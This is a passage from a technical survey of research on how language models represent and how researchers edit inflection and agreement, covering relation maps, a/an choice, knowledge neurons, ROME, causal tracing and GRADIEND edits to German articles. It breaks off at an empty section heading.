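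The scoring also overstates how well the method works, because both Hernandez and colleagues and Xia and Kalita compare only the first token of the answer. This is fine for "walked", which has its own token in most vocabularies. But if the tokenizer splits an inflected form into a stem and an ending, the correct first token is the stem, and a map that merely copies the word is scored as correct without producing an ending. Most of the past-tense forms that Reif and colleagues counted for Llama-3.1-8B have no token of their own.

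Xia and Kalita's appendix has some data on this. For three relations, they counted how often the top prediction from W alone was the full form, only a stem, or something else:

| Relation | Full form | Stem only | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in "-tion" | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in "-ness" | 7 | 35 | 6 |

Xia and Kalita cite these counts as evidence that the map consistently prefers full forms. The plural counts do show this and are probably the best evidence in the paper, but the "-ness" counts show the opposite. In one of their printed examples, the map should turn "compose" into "composer", but it ranks "compos" first. In another, it correctly ranks "borrower" first for "borrow", followed by "lender" and "debtor", so it seems to follow the noun's meaning at least as much as its form.

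Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found the copying problem by a different method. They applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. The map for naming a word's first letter worked well for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Some of the 93% for superlatives may therefore come from copying that token. Maps for different relations were often interchangeable when their answers shared a property. The map for the gender associated with occupations even did better on personality traits than the map computed from personality traits. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as gender or country. A high score for one relation is thus weak evidence that the model has a separate operation for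 it.

These results all concern real words in prompts that resemble a grammar exercise, with eight solved examples. Xia and Kalita assumed, but did not test, that models inflect words the same way in ordinary text. Nobody in these studies tried an invented verb, which would require a different score because "plinked" is unlikely to have its own token for the map to find.

### Choosing "a" or "an" by sound

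The choice between "a" and "an" is easier to test on new words, because both answers are existing tokens. It is not strictly inflection, since the article is a separate word, but inflection often involves the same kind of choice, as with the German plural endings. The choice depends on the sound of the next word, not its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". A language model receives no sound, and for a common word it receives no letters either, but it does receive the articles that come before the word.

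In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Sangwoo Kim and Sangah Lee tested whether the token embeddings of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families encode whether a token begins with a vowel sound. They labelled a token as beginning with a vowel sound if at least 95% of its occurrences after an article in Wikipedia followed "an". They trained a linear classifier on roughly 9,000 tokens whose first letter agrees with this label, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour", "honor", "one" and "unique". A classifier that relied on the first letter would have got every exception wrong. Theirs got 41 of 41 right in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

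A single direction contained the whole distinction. After Kim and Lee removed that direction from all the embeddings, neither a new linear classifier nor a small neural network could recover the distinction better than chance. Grammatical number in BERT took up more directions, and Hao and Linzen needed eight for their strongest edit.

### Invented tokens that differ in one respect

Kim and Lee then ran a wug test without spellings. They drew 500 random vectors with the same average and spread as the embeddings of real words, and made 30 versions of each by setting the component along d to different values α. They inserted these one at a time into an unused slot in the vocabulary. The model then had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the invented token as the noun. Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", so the sentence gave no hint about which to use. The answer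 began with "I saw", and Kim and Lee compared the probabilities of "a" and "an" as the next word.

When α was set to the average for words that begin with a consonant sound, almost all the invented tokens got "a". When it was set to the average for vowel sounds, most of them got "an", though by a smaller margin. Kim and Lee attribute this to "a" being much more common in English.

This is stronger evidence of a productive rule than correct articles before real words, because a model that writes "an hour" may have memorised the pair. Invented spellings, as in ordinary wug tests, reduce that risk but tend to resemble real words. The random vectors have no spelling and are not close to any real token. Their cosine similarity to the nearest one averaged about 0.2, compared with about 0.7 for real words, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The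 versions of each token differ only in α, so only α can cause the model to switch from "a" to "an".

The result also counts against analogy based on overall similarity, because everything else about the token is random. A model that judged similarity by this property alone, however, would behave just like one with a rule. An abrupt switch at some value of α would be evidence for a rule, but Kim and Lee report averages over 500 tokens, which would look gradual even if every token switched abruptly. They call only the model's behaviour "rule-like" and do not claim that the model applies a symbolic rule.

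They repeated the test in four other languages, with one model for each. In French, the choice is between "le" or "la" and "l'", and in Italian it is between "un" and "uno". The form of the Korean object particle depends on whether the word before it ends in a consonant. In Turkish, the ending that means "at" or "in" matches the preceding vowel, as in "evde" (at home) and "okulda" (at school). Changing the component along the corresponding direction shifted the choice in all four languages. The Turkish result is the most relevant to morphology because this ending is a true case inflection.

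### Where the word gets its value

In these experiments, the researchers decided whether the invented word counted as beginning with a vowel. When a new word appears in ordinary text, a model has to work that out from the spelling or from other sentences that contain the word. The test therefore covers only the second step, choosing the article based on that property. It also leaves out words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, including most really new words.

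The property may not even be a sound. Kim and Lee's labels came from the articles, so "goes with 'an'" describes d as well as "begins with a vowel sound" does. Their last experiment strengthens this doubt. When they asked the models directly whether the invented noun began with a vowel or consonant sound, changing α had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. Kim and Lee conclude that the information models use for writing is separate from what they can report about pronunciation. Alternatively, the models may sort words into two classes that matter only for the article, much as German nouns have genders. They would then have learned each word's class separately, and only the step from class to article would be general.

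### Choosing the article before the noun

English articles pose another problem, because the model has to choose one before it has written the next word. Kim and Lee suspected that the model predicts the next word before it chooses the article. They trained a linear map from the hidden state that predicts the article to the one that predicts the word after it. Accuracy peaked in the late layers, where the correct word was among the map's top five predictions in about 90% of cases, far more often than in a control with random words in place of the article. They kept only cases in which the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often models plan ahead in ordinary text.

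They then used the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier hidden state that corresponds to d. Setting the component along that direction to its average value for the other article changed the model's choice in 84% to 90% of cases in the three small models. The figure was 86% in Llama-3.3-70B, and the same method worked in 75% of French cases and 66% of Italian ones.

This part of the evidence is less convincing than the experiment with invented tokens. In the last layers, the hidden state presumably already contains the chosen article, and "an" strongly indicates that a vowel sound will follow. The map may have learned to use the article as a clue. If so, running the map in reverse would mainly recover a direction for "an" itself, and pushing along that direction would naturally make the model write "an". The edit works only in the last few layers, as expected under either explanation.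 The experiment with invented tokens avoids this problem because it changes the noun and leaves the model to predict the article.

### What an edit to this step would have to change

Hernandez and colleagues did use W to edit hidden states. To make the model give the answer o′ instead of o, they add

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the subject's hidden state. In the toy example, making "play" produce "walked" requires changing the output by (3, 3.9) − (1, 5.6) = (2, −1.7). Dividing by the slopes 2 and 1.4 gives Δs = (1, −1.2), so the edited state is (1, 2.8). That is almost the hidden state of "walk", which was (1, 3).

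The same thing happens in GPT-J. For the past tense, Hernandez and colleagues inverted only the 182 strongest of W's 4,096 directions, because the weak ones add noise, and the edit succeeded 97% of the time. When prompted for the past tense of "close", the edited model produced "walked". This is good evidence that the model uses the part of the hidden state that W acts on. But the edit only replaced one verb with another during one run. It did not change the past-tense rule, and the past tense of "walk" was still "walked". Xia and Kalita made no edits.

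Kim and Lee's interventions don't change the rule either. Giving an invented token a different α changes how the model classifies that one word. Doing the same to the embedding of "hour" would probably make the model write "a hour", which would be a single-word edit. Their change to the hidden state before the article is a feature-value edit, which at best makes the model predict a different sound. In both cases, the model still pairs vowel sounds with "an". A rule edit would have to reverse that pairing for every word, presumably by changing the late-layer weights that turn the property into a score for each article.

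The past tense would be harder to edit because W is not stored anywhere in GPT-J. It summarises what more than half of the model's 28 layers do together, so an editor could not overwrite it directly. The editor would have to find changes to the weights that together produce the desired change in W, but only where the context calls for a past tense. If the new form were "walken", the model would also have to write "walk" and then the ending, and W describes only the first step.

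A single matrix leads to both the regular plural "societies" and the irregular plural "children". If the past tense works the same way, a change that affects "walked" may well affect irregular forms such as "went" too. Sparing the irregular verbs would require some feature in the hidden states that separates them from regular ones, and neither Hernandez and colleagues nor Xia and Kalita looked for one.

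## Fact-editing methods applied to grammar

Permanently changing a rule of inflection requires changing the model's weights, and the best-known methods for doing so were developed to edit facts. They can, for example, make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tried two fact-editing methods on English agreement. Both methods treat the MLP layers as a kind of memory, and how they do this explains much of what happened in the experiments.

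### MLP layers as a memory

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues interpret the two steps of an MLP, expanding the hidden state and shrinking it back, as a lookup. Without its constant terms, the output for a hidden state x is

MLP(x) = φ(x · k₁)v₁ + φ(x · k₂)v₂ + …

where φ is the nonlinear function. Each neuron has a key k, which consists of its weights in the first matrix, and a value v, which consists of its weights in the second. The better x matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to the hidden state. (The keys and values of attention heads are something else.) Geva and colleagues conjecture that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that usually come next. The patterns can be shallow. According to Niu and colleagues, one example is periods of time that end with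 the letter "a".

Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are a good unit for this kind of analysis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends neurons in its title, while *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) favours features instead.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. Given "The capital of Ireland is" and a blank, they score each neuron by

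score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation is set to αw̄. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from off to normal, and the integral adds up the slopes along the way. This technique is called integrated gradients. The slope at the normal activation alone could be misleading, because a neuron that has already raised the probability as far as it can has a slope near zero.

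Adding up the slopes gives the total change in probability, so the score is P(w̄) − P(0). If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.5 normally and 0.3 with the neuron off, the neuron's score is 0.2.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues select the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the top-scoring one. They then keep only those that recur across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. They add this second step to remove neurons for "syntactic or lexical information", which they count as false positives.

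They found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The number of neurons is small partly because they adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five. The 29% drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score had already selected neurons that lower the probability when switched off. The 31% rise is better evidence because the selection didn't guarantee it.

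### Rewriting one association with ROME

The other method, ROME (rank-one model editing), edits the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat the second matrix of an MLP, W, as the whole memory. The activations of all the neurons together form a single key k, and the memory returns the value Wk.

Meng and colleagues decided where to edit by using causal tracing, a form of the causal mediation analysis described earlier. They added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored one hidden state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from states just before the answer, the most effective were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the MLPs contributed far more than attention. They concluded that these MLPs retrieve information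 about the subject and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.

The edit itself has three steps. The key k\* is the average activation vector at the last token of the subject, taken over a set of short random texts that end with it. The value v\* comes from a search for a vector that makes "Paris" likely without changing how the model would continue "Space Needle is a". The last step changes the matrix:

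Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how large the entries of typical keys are and how they vary together. The added part has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. Adding it disturbs what the memory returns for other keys less than any other change that makes the memory return v\* for k\*. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer after 99.8% of the edits.

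### How far a ROME edit reaches

Multiplying the new matrix by the key k of some other word gives

Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The number s(k) is the share of the edit that the other word receives. It is 1 for the edited word and falls as the other word's key becomes less similar to the edited word's key.

Suppose keys have only two entries. The first is 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones, and the second varies by noun. An editor wants "the authors" to take "is". The key of "authors" is (2, 1), and W has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the memory returns (2, 2). The value (4, 0) leads to "is". Over a large sample of text, the squares of the two entries average 4 and 1, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal.

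This gives C⁻¹k\* = (0.5, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 2. The required change is (4, 0) − (2, 2) = (2, −2), so Λ = (1, −1). The new matrix has rows (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1).

| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| authors | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | 1 |
| writers | (2, 0.8) | (2, 1.6) | (3.8, −0.2) | 0.9 |
| pilots | (2, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | 0 |

"Pilots" is plural, like "authors", but the edit does not affect it because ROME uses C⁻¹ to protect other memories, giving less weight to whatever is large in many keys. Without C⁻¹, "pilots" would receive a share of 0.6. A rule for plural subjects depends on what their keys have in common, so this protection against side effects makes such a rule harder to edit.

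Using the average plural key, (2, 0), could help. Every plural subject would then receive a share of 1, and every singular subject would receive −1 and move equally far in the opposite direction, so the edit might reverse agreement throughout the language. This works only because one entry in the example marks number perfectly. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) takes a similar approach, with a key from the words for the relation instead of the subject. In "The past tense of walk is", the key would come from "past tense" instead of "walk".

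Even with the right key, a rank-one edit adds multiples of the same vector to every word. That may be enough for agreement, where all plural subjects should take the same verb form. But to replace "-ed" with "-en", the model has to lower the score of "walked" after one verb and "jumped" after another. A single vector could do this only if later layers turned it into a different change for each verb. This seems doubtful because Xia and Kalita found that adding a constant vector does not reproduce morphology, though they did not test weight edits.

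### Two number neurons in BERT

Niu and colleagues began with the knowledge-neuron method and the BLiMP minimal pairs. Their main test set has 1,000 pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", in which BERT has to predict the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those"). The set contains 283 combinations of determiner and noun. They inserted each combination into all 1,000 sentences and searched for neurons that recurred across them. The method had been designed to filter out grammar by varying the wording around a fact, but they kept the grammar the same and varied everything else.

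One neuron, number 1094 in the tenth layer, appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, number 2096 in the eleventh layer, appeared only for singular determiners. The paper's main text reports that it appeared for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that", while the appendix gives 88% and 81%.

The appendix also shows that the singular is less neatly localised than this suggests. A neuron in the last layer appeared in 92% of the combinations with "this" and 90% of those with "that", but Niu and colleagues excluded it because it was also strong in 3% of the combinations with "these". Another neuron appeared in 85% of the combinations with "that" and none with "this", so it seems to be tied to the word "that" rather than to the singular.

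Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of all the plural determiners tested, including "several", "both" and "various", which were not used in the search. It raised the probability of most of the singular ones and had little effect on neutral ones such as "the". This is a good result on the transfer check described earlier. Switching off the singular neuron had a weaker, opposite effect.

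These shifts rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs in which it chose the correct one:

| Test sentences | No edit | Number neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 100 | 94.8 |
| Irregular noun, as in "those oases" | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Adjective in between, as in "these gray books" | 97.1 | 94.4 |
| Adjective and irregular noun | 97.4 | 95.4 |

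These scores are still far above chance, so BERT can choose the right determiner without these neurons. It is unclear whether activating them could change the choice, for example by turning on the plural neuron before a singular noun, because the main experiments only switched neurons off. Hao and Linzen's edit reversed most of BERT's verb choices, so the weak result here is probably due more to the method than to BERT's grammar being hard to edit.

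The result also depends on what the model has to predict. When BERT was given the determiner and had to choose the noun form, as in "that grocery store" or "that grocery stores", the search returned about 30 neurons each for singular and plural, instead of one. Choosing between "store" and "stores" is closer to inflection than choosing among four determiners, and the neurons behind it are evidently much more dispersed. Suppressing the neurons for subject-verb agreement had less effect in Llama-2-7B than in GPT-2, which Niu and colleagues attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

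### ROME on agreement, capitals and occupations

The evidence on ROME and agreement is one worked example. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it would continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The edited model also used "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used "are" after "The pilots near the taxi drivers" and "The pilots near the dancers".

They consider this a failure to generalise, but the formula predicts it, since the key came from "the authors". By the usual standards for editing facts, it is even a success, because editing the Space Needle's location should not change the Eiffel Tower's. In this report's terms, ROME made a single-word edit, and the example gives little evidence about whether GPT-2 XL has a rule for agreement that some other edit could change.

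The remaining two tests use facts. The symmetry test checks that, after an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" rather than "Italy". The related-words test checks that, after an edit that makes Anaxagoras work in linguistics, the model describes him as a linguist and no longer as a philosopher. Between 96% and 100% of the edits themselves succeeded, but GPT-2 XL passed the symmetry test in only about a quarter of cases and the related-words test in 52%. Llama-2-7B passed them in about a third and 58%.

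The formula also explains why symmetry is harder. "Anaxagoras" is the subject before and after the rewording, so the key stays the same and the edit may take effect. Reversing the sentence makes "Rome" the subject instead of "Canada", and the edit was not meant to affect the key for "Rome". Meng and colleagues note that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

### Do MLPs store knowledge?

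Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store only "token expression patterns", their term for tendencies of certain tokens to appear in certain contexts, and not knowledge. Some parts of their argument are stronger than others.

The argument begins with the claim that the same methods locate and edit both facts and grammar. This is weak evidence that one mechanism handles both, because a search that ranks neurons by their effect on a prediction will find some neurons for any prediction. The results for facts and grammar are also not very similar. In BERT, the initial search found between 2 and 10 neurons on average for the various determiner tests, and between 0.2 and 29 for the factual relations, a range so wide that almost any result would fall within it. Niu and colleagues also measured how similar the neuron scores were from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-2, all the determiner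 tests scored between 0.15 and 0.24, lower than every factual relation (0.27 to 0.76).

The next claim is that the number neurons follow word statistics and not grammar. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The observation is correct, but switching off a true plural neuron would have the same effect. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so it should become less likely when the model loses information about the plural. The effect on such words was also smaller than on words that require a plural.

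They also argue that if the neurons stored the knowledge, suppressing them should overturn the model's choice, but it rarely did. This is good evidence against the idea that a few neurons contain a whole grammatical category. It does not show that the knowledge lies outside the MLPs, because BERT has more than 36,000 other MLP neurons that could store it.

Finally, someone who believes that Rome is the capital of Canada also believes that Canada's capital is Rome, but ROME's edits do not carry over to the reversed statement. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ROME gives a model new knowledge. But ROME inserts an association at one key, and what the model learned in training may not have the same limits. Finding out would require testing, in both directions, facts the model already knew.

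The experiments indicate that both methods mostly change which tokens follow a given word or context, and that neither has yet changed a grammatical rule. The plural neuron's effect on "several" and "both" suggests that MLPs contain something more general than associations between individual words.

### Does finding the right place help?

Locating a fact or a grammatical feature before editing it seems like common sense. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it works. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer. They then edited the same facts with ROME at nine different layers and calculated how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

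rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If the new answer goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). Most other layers showed no clear relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

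Those percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and four editing methods. In these experiments, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, although the choice of layer left much more of it unexplained. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle layers.

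Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at the default layer of a software library.

Tracing can still be useful for understanding a model. It tests where information is during a run, whereas someone editing the model needs to know where changing the weights will have the desired effect. Hase and colleagues studied only facts in short English prompts and warn that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. Location could matter more in morphology, since a rule edit has to take effect where the model combines a verb with its tense, and an early edit to the verb alone might not affect that step.

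In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) found that the parts of a network most relevant to a task can be the hardest to edit. They trained a mask to select the half of GPT-2's parameters, called the circuit, that best performed a classification task, such as judging statements like "A cat is a kind of animal". They then fine-tuned either the circuit or the other half on false statements, such as "A cat is a kind of plant", setting the remaining parameters to zero. Afterwards, the median probability of the false answer was about 0.04% in the circuit and 99% in the other half. With a random split, the two halves did about equally well.

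A circuit that Ge and colleagues had found using BLiMP's determiner-noun pairs was also harder to edit than the other half of the model's parameters. But the edits were still to facts about categories, so this does not show that grammar is harder to edit where it is stored. The circuits also gave the original answers a higher probability before editing, so fine-tuning may have had to shift the probabilities further. And each half was edited with the other set to zero, so neither worked as it does in the complete model, which was easier to edit than either half.

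### Editing a rule in several layers

In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edit rules, though from mathematics and physics, not grammar. They collected 200 rules and wrote a false version of each. For example, the geometric mean of a and b becomes √(a + b) instead of √(ab). Each rule appears as a formula, a description in words and a worked example, such as √(16 + 9) = 5.

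Causal tracing in four models pointed to early layers for formulas and descriptions and to later ones for examples. In GPT-J, the peaks were at layers 2 to 4 and 13 to 15. Wang and colleagues therefore make one update for formulas and descriptions in the early layers and another for examples in the middle layers. Their method builds on MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several neighbouring layers. These are some of the results for Qwen2-7B, in percent:

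| Method | Applies the new rule to numbers | Consistent across all three forms |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| Separate updates, all in the usual layers | 50.6 | 82.5 |
| Separate updates, in the layers found by tracing | 63.9 | 84.9 |
| Full method | 64.6 | 87.6 |

Most of the gain in consistency appears without the choice of layers that Wang and colleagues emphasise. ROME and MEMIT edited each form on its own, so the jump from about 20% to 82.5% probably comes mainly from editing all three. Using the layers found by tracing improved the application to numbers by 13 points in this model and 5 in Llama-3-8B. This is some evidence that tracing can guide editing, contrary to what Hase and colleagues found for facts. The evidence would be stronger if Wang and colleagues had also tried moving the examples to layers that tracing did not identify.

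The full method had considerable side effects, scoring only 34% to 52% across the four models on locality, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same.

The approach may also be difficult to transfer to morphology, because it relies on each rule having a name, such as "geometric mean", that appears in the prompt and gives the edit a subject to use as its key. The sentence "Yesterday she walked" contains no name for the past-tense rule. To change that rule, an editor would need a key that is shared by all regular verbs when a past tense is due, but not by irregular verbs such as "go".

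## Editing the German article system

Drechsel and colleagues tested whether language models choose German articles by rule or from memory. They computed how each weight would have to change for the model to prefer a different article, then checked which other articles the edit affected. Unlike a ROME edit, this method did not require finding a key for the rule, because the researchers did not choose a place for the edit.

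### Six articles for twelve cells

Sorted by form, the singular articles fill these cells of the paradigm:

| Article | Cells |
|---|---|
| der | masculine nominative, feminine dative, feminine genitive |
| die | feminine nominative, feminine accusative |
| das | neuter nominative, neuter accusative |
| den | masculine accusative |
| dem | masculine dative, neuter dative |
| des | masculine genitive, neuter genitive |

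"Der" appears before a masculine subject in "Der Mann schläft" (the man is sleeping), before a feminine noun in the dative in "Ich helfe der Frau" (I am helping the woman), and before a feminine noun in the genitive in "das Haus der Frau" (the woman's house).

These sentences allow the test described earlier. If an edit that produces "Die Mann schläft" also produces "Ich helfe die Frau", the model may have stored "der" without distinguishing the paradigm cells it fills.

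### How GRADIEND computes an edit

The method, GRADIEND (short for "gradient encoder-decoder"), comes from research on social bias. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) used it to weaken or strengthen associations with gender, race and religion in seven models. They say that words of more than one token remain an unsolved problem in models that write from left to right. This doesn't affect articles, which are single tokens, but it would affect a new past tense such as "walken".

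To compute an edit from "der" to "die", the experimenter hides the article in "Der Mann schläft" and calculates the model's loss twice, once for the right article and once for the swapped one. The loss for an article is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives

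D = ∇F − ∇A = ∇[s("die") − s("der")]

where ∇F belongs to the right article, ∇A to the swapped one, and s is the score the model gives a word before it turns scores into probabilities. The second equality holds because the logarithm of a probability is the word's score minus a term that is the same for all words. Adding a small multiple of D to the weights therefore raises "die" relative to "der". In a sentence with a feminine subject, "die" is the right article and "der" the swapped one, so D favours "der".

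GRADIEND then compresses each gradient into a single number h between −1 and 1, and expands h into a change for every weight:

h = tanh(wₑ · ∇A + bₑ)

dec(h) = h·w_d + b_d

Training adjusts wₑ, bₑ, w_d and b_d until dec(h) is as close as possible to D. The input is the gradient for the swapped article because the model usually gives the correct article a probability near 1, which makes the correct article's gradient almost zero. If the correct article, "der", has a probability of 0.98, the slope of its loss with respect to its own score is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02. If the swapped article, "die", has a probability of 0.01, the slope is −0.99.

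Each edit uses two cells that differ only in gender or only in case, such as the masculine and feminine nominative. Training also includes sentences from the other ten cells, where the "swapped" article is the same as the right one, so D is zero and h should be zero. After training, the experimenter sets h to 1 or −1, depending on the direction of the swap, and changes the model with the formula from the first section, W̃ = W + α·dec(h).

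In a toy model with two weights, D might be (0.4, −0.2) for a change from "der" to "die", (−0.4, 0.2) for the reverse, and (0, 0) for every other cell. Training would produce w_d = (0.4, −0.2), b_d = 0 and h values of 1, −1 and 0. With α = 0.5, the edit from "der" to "die" would turn the weights (1, 2) into (1.2, 1.9).

Drechsel and colleagues describe the sentences from the other cells as a "do-not-change" constraint. They constrain the edit much less than this suggests. If b_d is zero, the w_d with the smallest squared error is

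w_d = (h₁D₁ + h₂D₂ + …) / (h₁² + h₂² + …)

A sentence with D = 0 adds nothing to the numerator. If the third sentence in the toy example had an h of 0.5 instead of 0, w_d would be about (0.36, −0.18), which is shorter but points the same way. The encoder learns from the other cells to output zero for their gradients, but the experimenter doesn't use the encoder when making the edit. The new weights apply to every sentence, and the training doesn't penalise an edit for changing "Ich helfe der Frau".

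GRADIEND's compression may not be necessary. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared GRADIEND with a plain average of the gradient differences in ten models. Their 15 tasks included pronoun number and person but not German articles. The average changed the models' predictions at least as well as GRADIEND did. The comparison also supports the distinction between reading a feature and controlling it, since directions computed from hidden states were best at detecting a feature and directions computed from gradients were best at changing the output.

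### How strong to make the edit

Increasing α makes the new article more likely but eventually damages the model. Drechsel and colleagues measured the damage on 9,570 sentences from German news that contain no articles, other determiners or third-person pronouns. For models like BERT, they counted how many hidden words the model predicted correctly, and for models that write from left to right, they used perplexity. Of the α values they tried, they kept those that preserved at least 99% of the original quality, then chose the one that gave the new article the highest average probability in the cell the edit was meant to change.

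This limit is a sensible way to rule out edits that succeed by badly damaging the model. The edited versions of GermanBERT also scored 70.1 to 70.2 on a benchmark of 29 German language tasks, close to the original's 70.7. But because the news sentences contain no articles, the limit does little to detect damage to the article system itself.

The procedure also led to very different edit strengths. The chosen α ranges from 0.01 to 0.5 in GermanBERT and from 0.001 to 0.2 in ModernGBERT. A weak result for one edit may therefore only mean that its α was small.

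### Three patterns to look for

Drechsel and colleagues distinguish three patterns in which an edit could spread. The table shows what a complete edit from "der" to "die", derived from the masculine and feminine nominative, would do under each pattern. The six cells that the table leaves out should keep their articles in all three.

| Cell | No edit | Trained cell only | Related cells | Spillover |
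|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | der | die | die | die |
| Masculine accusative | den | den | die | den |
| Masculine dative | dem | dem | der | dem |
| Masculine genitive | des | des | der | des |
| Feminine dative | der | der | der | die |
| Feminine genitive | der | der | der | die |

The "related cells" pattern would be a feature-value edit, because the model treats masculine nouns as feminine in every case. A change in the trained cell alone would be a narrow rule edit, because only the masculine nominative gets a new form. Spillover is a change in other cells that use "der" but share neither the gender nor the case of the trained cell. Drechsel and colleagues take the first two patterns as signs of a rule and spillover as a sign of memorised associations.

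### What the edits changed

The researchers took sentences from German Wikipedia and sorted them into the twelve combinations of gender and case with the language-processing software spaCy, with 16,000 to 61,000 sentences in each. The six models range from GermanBERT, with 109 million parameters, to a version of LLaMA with 3.2 billion.

The next table shows how much three edits from "der" to "die" raised the average probability of "die" in GermanBERT, in percentage points. For each edit, the cell where it was meant to replace "der" is in bold.

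| Cells used for the edit | α | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Text without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine nominative | 0.01 | **0.04** | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Feminine accusative and dative | 0.1 | 0.05 | **0.33** | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Feminine accusative and genitive | 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.40 | **1.85** | 0.18 |

The third edit is the clearest example of spillover. It was computed to make the feminine genitive look like the accusative, but its effect was three quarters as large in the feminine dative as in the genitive, and about a third as large in the masculine nominative. Neither effect would be expected from a change from genitive to accusative.

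If the reverse edit, from "die" to "der", made feminine nouns masculine in every case, "der" would become less likely in the feminine dative, because the masculine dative article is "dem". When Drechsel and colleagues computed the edit from the masculine and feminine nominatives, "der" instead became more likely in the feminine dative and genitive in every model except LLaMA. The edit seems to have promoted the word "der" even where it was already correct.

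Other effects did fit a change of gender. The same reverse edit made "des" more likely in the masculine genitive, as expected if the model now favoured masculine forms. "Des" also became more likely in the neuter genitive, which Drechsel and colleagues count as another kind of spillover. They conclude that the edits combine grammatical generalisation with effects tied to the article itself.

Whether a change in the neuter genitive counts as spillover depends on how one states the rule. Masculine and neuter articles are identical in the dative and genitive, so a compact grammar of German could have a single rule that assigns "des" to both genders in the genitive, and an edit to that rule would have to affect both. Similarly, one rule could assign "der" to the feminine dative and genitive, and the third edit in the table would then have spread largely within that rule.

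A compact rule for feminine nouns doesn't explain all the edits, because it cannot account for the spread to the masculine nominative. Under that rule, the edits computed from the feminine accusative and dative should spread more to the feminine genitive than to the masculine nominative, but the opposite happened in both models. In GBERT, the increase was 4.20 points in the dative, 0.70 in the masculine nominative and 0.45 in the genitive. In ModernGBERT, the increases were 13.73, 8.09 and 4.83 points.

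### Small shifts and uneven strengths

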